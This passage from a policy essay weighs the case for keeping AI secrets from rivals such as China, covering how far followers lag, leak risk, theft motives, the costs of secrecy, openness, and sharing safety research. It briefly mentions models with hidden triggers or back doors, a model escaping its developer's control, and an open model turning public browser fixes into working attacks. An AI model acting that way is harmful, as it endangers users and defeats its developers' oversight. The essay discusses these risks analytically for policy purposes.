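or 3.7 months. By then the leader has moved on, and the lag is still 3.7 months. In this example, the lag depends on how much the secret is worth, not on how long it stays secret.

The same formula gives a lag of about ten months for a rival with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though it calls its o1 figure speculative. Yet R1 was only 4.3 months behind. Unless OpenAI had delayed o1's release, DeepSeek must have closed some of the gap with better methods, better data or outputs from other companies' models.

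Followers may also reach the same score by building on an open model. People quoted in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* say that DeepSeek gives the other Chinese companies a strong open base model, and that those companies close the remaining gap in post-training. This account is second-hand, but if it's right, a company could match an American model released months earlier while knowing very little about how its developer made it.

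The lag might even be short because secrets leak. Abiri lists open publication, security breaches and staff who change jobs among the ways AI knowledge spreads. If leaks help followers keep up, a short lag is a reason to improve security.

Histories of individual techniques would be better evidence, but they are also biased, because outsiders can study only the secrets that came out. The secrets kept longest are therefore missing from the record.

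### Whether a rival can use it, and whether protection works

The second and third premises are in tension. Rivals with the staff and equipment to use a stolen method are also the most likely to discover it independently, so a rival that would never have found it probably lacks the absorptive capacity to use it.

This problem mostly doesn't apply to weights, because many organisations can run a model that very few could build. Secrecy also makes sense against a skilled rival that is short of chips, because such a rival could apply a finished method but may lack the computing power for the experiments that led to it. China's leading developers roughly fit that description. Lohn estimates that they are about half a year behind the American leaders, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

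The fourth premise has the weakest evidence, since nobody has published a comparison of losses at different security levels. It also depends on what other companies do. Suppose four companies know the same secret and each has a 10% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, the total risk falls only to 28%, compared with 4% if all four do. A single company therefore has little reason to pay for strict security to protect an insight that its competitors also have.

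This is a good argument for the mandatory standards Lohn recommends. He suggests applying them only to companies that can afford them, for instance by using the $500m revenue threshold in California's law. He would also require companies to prove they have good security before they receive public support, such as financing for data centres.

### What a delay buys

The most ambitious argument for secrecy is that a secure lead gives a company time to be cautious. A company seven months ahead could spend two months testing a model or fixing a dangerous flaw and still release it first. If a rival steals the weights, the company loses that lead immediately and may feel it has to skip the tests.

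This works only if the company is ahead of all its rivals, domestic as well as foreign. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about 3 points of each other, compared with the 8-point gap to open-weight models. Keeping secrets from China doesn't give a company a lead over its domestic rivals. The company must also choose to use its lead to proceed more cautiously instead of extending it.

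Abiri objects that leads last months, while the risks of careless development can be permanent. He is arguing against giving up safety rules to win a race, and a company can guard its weights without giving up any. But his point is still a reason not to treat every extra month of lead as worth any sacrifice. He accepts that a short lead could be very valuable if it gave a country a decisive advantage, such as the ability to secure its critical infrastructure.

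Cybersecurity shows how a delay of a few months can help. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In a separate test, Epoch AI found that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but hadn't yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If defenders get a closed model with this ability half a year before attackers can download one, they can find and repair many flaws in that time. Lohn warns that installing the repairs is harder than writing them, because some systems can't be shut down for it. The delay helps little if the owners of those systems don't use it.

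### What theft would do for China

The value of a delay also depends on what the rival wants. Lohn thinks American companies want the most capable system regardless of cost, in the hope of building one that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China, in his view, wants its models used as widely as possible, so its companies give away models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many jobs.

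Lohn's main evidence is that China declines American AI technology. Beijing blocks American AI services, and in April 2026 the American commerce secretary told the Senate that China hadn't bought any of the advanced chips Washington had recently agreed to sell it. He suggests that the Communist Party fears relying on technology that Washington could cut off in a crisis, or on models with foreign values or hidden triggers built in.

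On this account, stealing weights, training methods or chip technology would help Chinese industry and take customers and influence away from American companies. Lohn adds a newer motive. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public, so China would have to steal it to find out what it can do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unpatched software flaws. A spy might want such a list more than the weights, but it isn't a CTA because it wouldn't help anyone build a model.

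If Lohn is right, methods that make models cheaper to train and run are a more attractive target than his American audience might assume, and protecting them would help American sales more than it would encourage caution.

But the two races probably overlap more than he suggests. He says himself that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, which suggests they are interested in the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released three months after he testified, competed with the leading American models. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards general AI. A government that relaxed its security because it believed China only wanted market share would be taking a large risk.

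### The cost to research and recruitment

Nobody seems to have measured how much secrecy slows AI research, but even a small slowdown adds up. A leader that works 10% more slowly loses 1.2 months of progress every year. In the earlier example, the secret gave the leader a 3.7-month lead. If protecting it caused a 10% slowdown, the lost progress would cancel out that lead in about three years.

The effect on recruitment could be worse. According to a survey that Abiri cites, 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. A laboratory that excluded people by nationality would lose a large share of these researchers, and some of them would legally take their tacit knowledge to its rivals.

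Lohn wants stricter protection but also wants the United States to admit more foreign students and researchers. He says American policies that repelled foreign talent have already helped China recruit. The two aims are compatible if companies restrict access by project and watch for suspicious behaviour, but much less so if they adopt weapons laboratories' citizenship rules.

### The case for openness

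Advocates of open research dispute the fifth premise most directly, because they think publication has benefits that secrecy prevents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open models give users more privacy, that wide scrutiny makes them safer, and that outside developers improve them at no cost to Meta. He also rejected the fourth premise, arguing that China is good at espionage and would get closed models anyway.

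Scrutiny is a strong argument for openness. Anyone can test public weights without the developer's permission, which is how researchers found that a Llama model had memorised whole books. Faster science is also a good argument. Hu's team, for example, published its improvements on DeepSeek's reasoning work, so DeepSeek and everyone else can use them. Even the most secretive companies draw on published work, so each would lose something if they all stopped publishing.

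The effect on competition is harder to judge. Free Chinese models let companies avoid paying American prices and keep sensitive data on their own servers, which those customers presumably welcome. Lohn counts this as a loss because it takes business from American companies and weakens Washington's influence over countries that depend on American technology.

Companies' views on openness tend to change with their competitive position. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without public weights, less than two years after Zuckerberg's essay, although Epoch AI reported that Meta planned to open some versions eventually. Baidu moved the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. A company that is behind has fewer secrets to lose and more to gain from outside help, so neither company's choice is much evidence of what is best for the public.

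Openness is also a matter of degree. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient from models that only their developer can use to models that anyone can download. A company could publish a safety test and keep its weights private, or let approved researchers examine the weights. The main argument for starting at the closed end is that a company can release weights later but can't take them back once they're out.

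### Sharing safety research with a rival

Some researchers accept most of the case for secrecy but want an exception for safety. If a Chinese model escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a weapon, the harm won't be confined to China, so the United States gains if Chinese developers know how to prevent it.

Safety research can also make models more capable. RLHF is the standard example, since it has made models safer in some ways but also far more useful.

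Bucknall and colleagues examined whether rivals could share research in four areas despite this problem. For each area, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by planting a back door.

| Area | Example with little risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
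| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country pushes for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software for testing models | A partner uses shared chips to train more capable models |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | The tests reveal how to get more out of a model, or contain weapons knowledge |

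They judged verification and protocols the easier areas. A tool that confirms a claim about a model usually doesn't improve the model, and protocols mostly write down what both sides already know. Evaluations are harder because testers try to bring out a model's full ability, using tricks that can be valuable in themselves. Telling a model to "think step by step" started as one such trick and greatly improved scores on many tasks.

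These are the researchers' own judgements, and they didn't estimate how much good the cooperation would do. The approach still looks sound, because it applies much the same test as NSM-25's definition of a CTA. Researchers could apply that test to each result, since the label "safety" doesn't determine the answer.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of its permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate similarly on standards for securing model weights, provided each keeps the details of its own defences secret.
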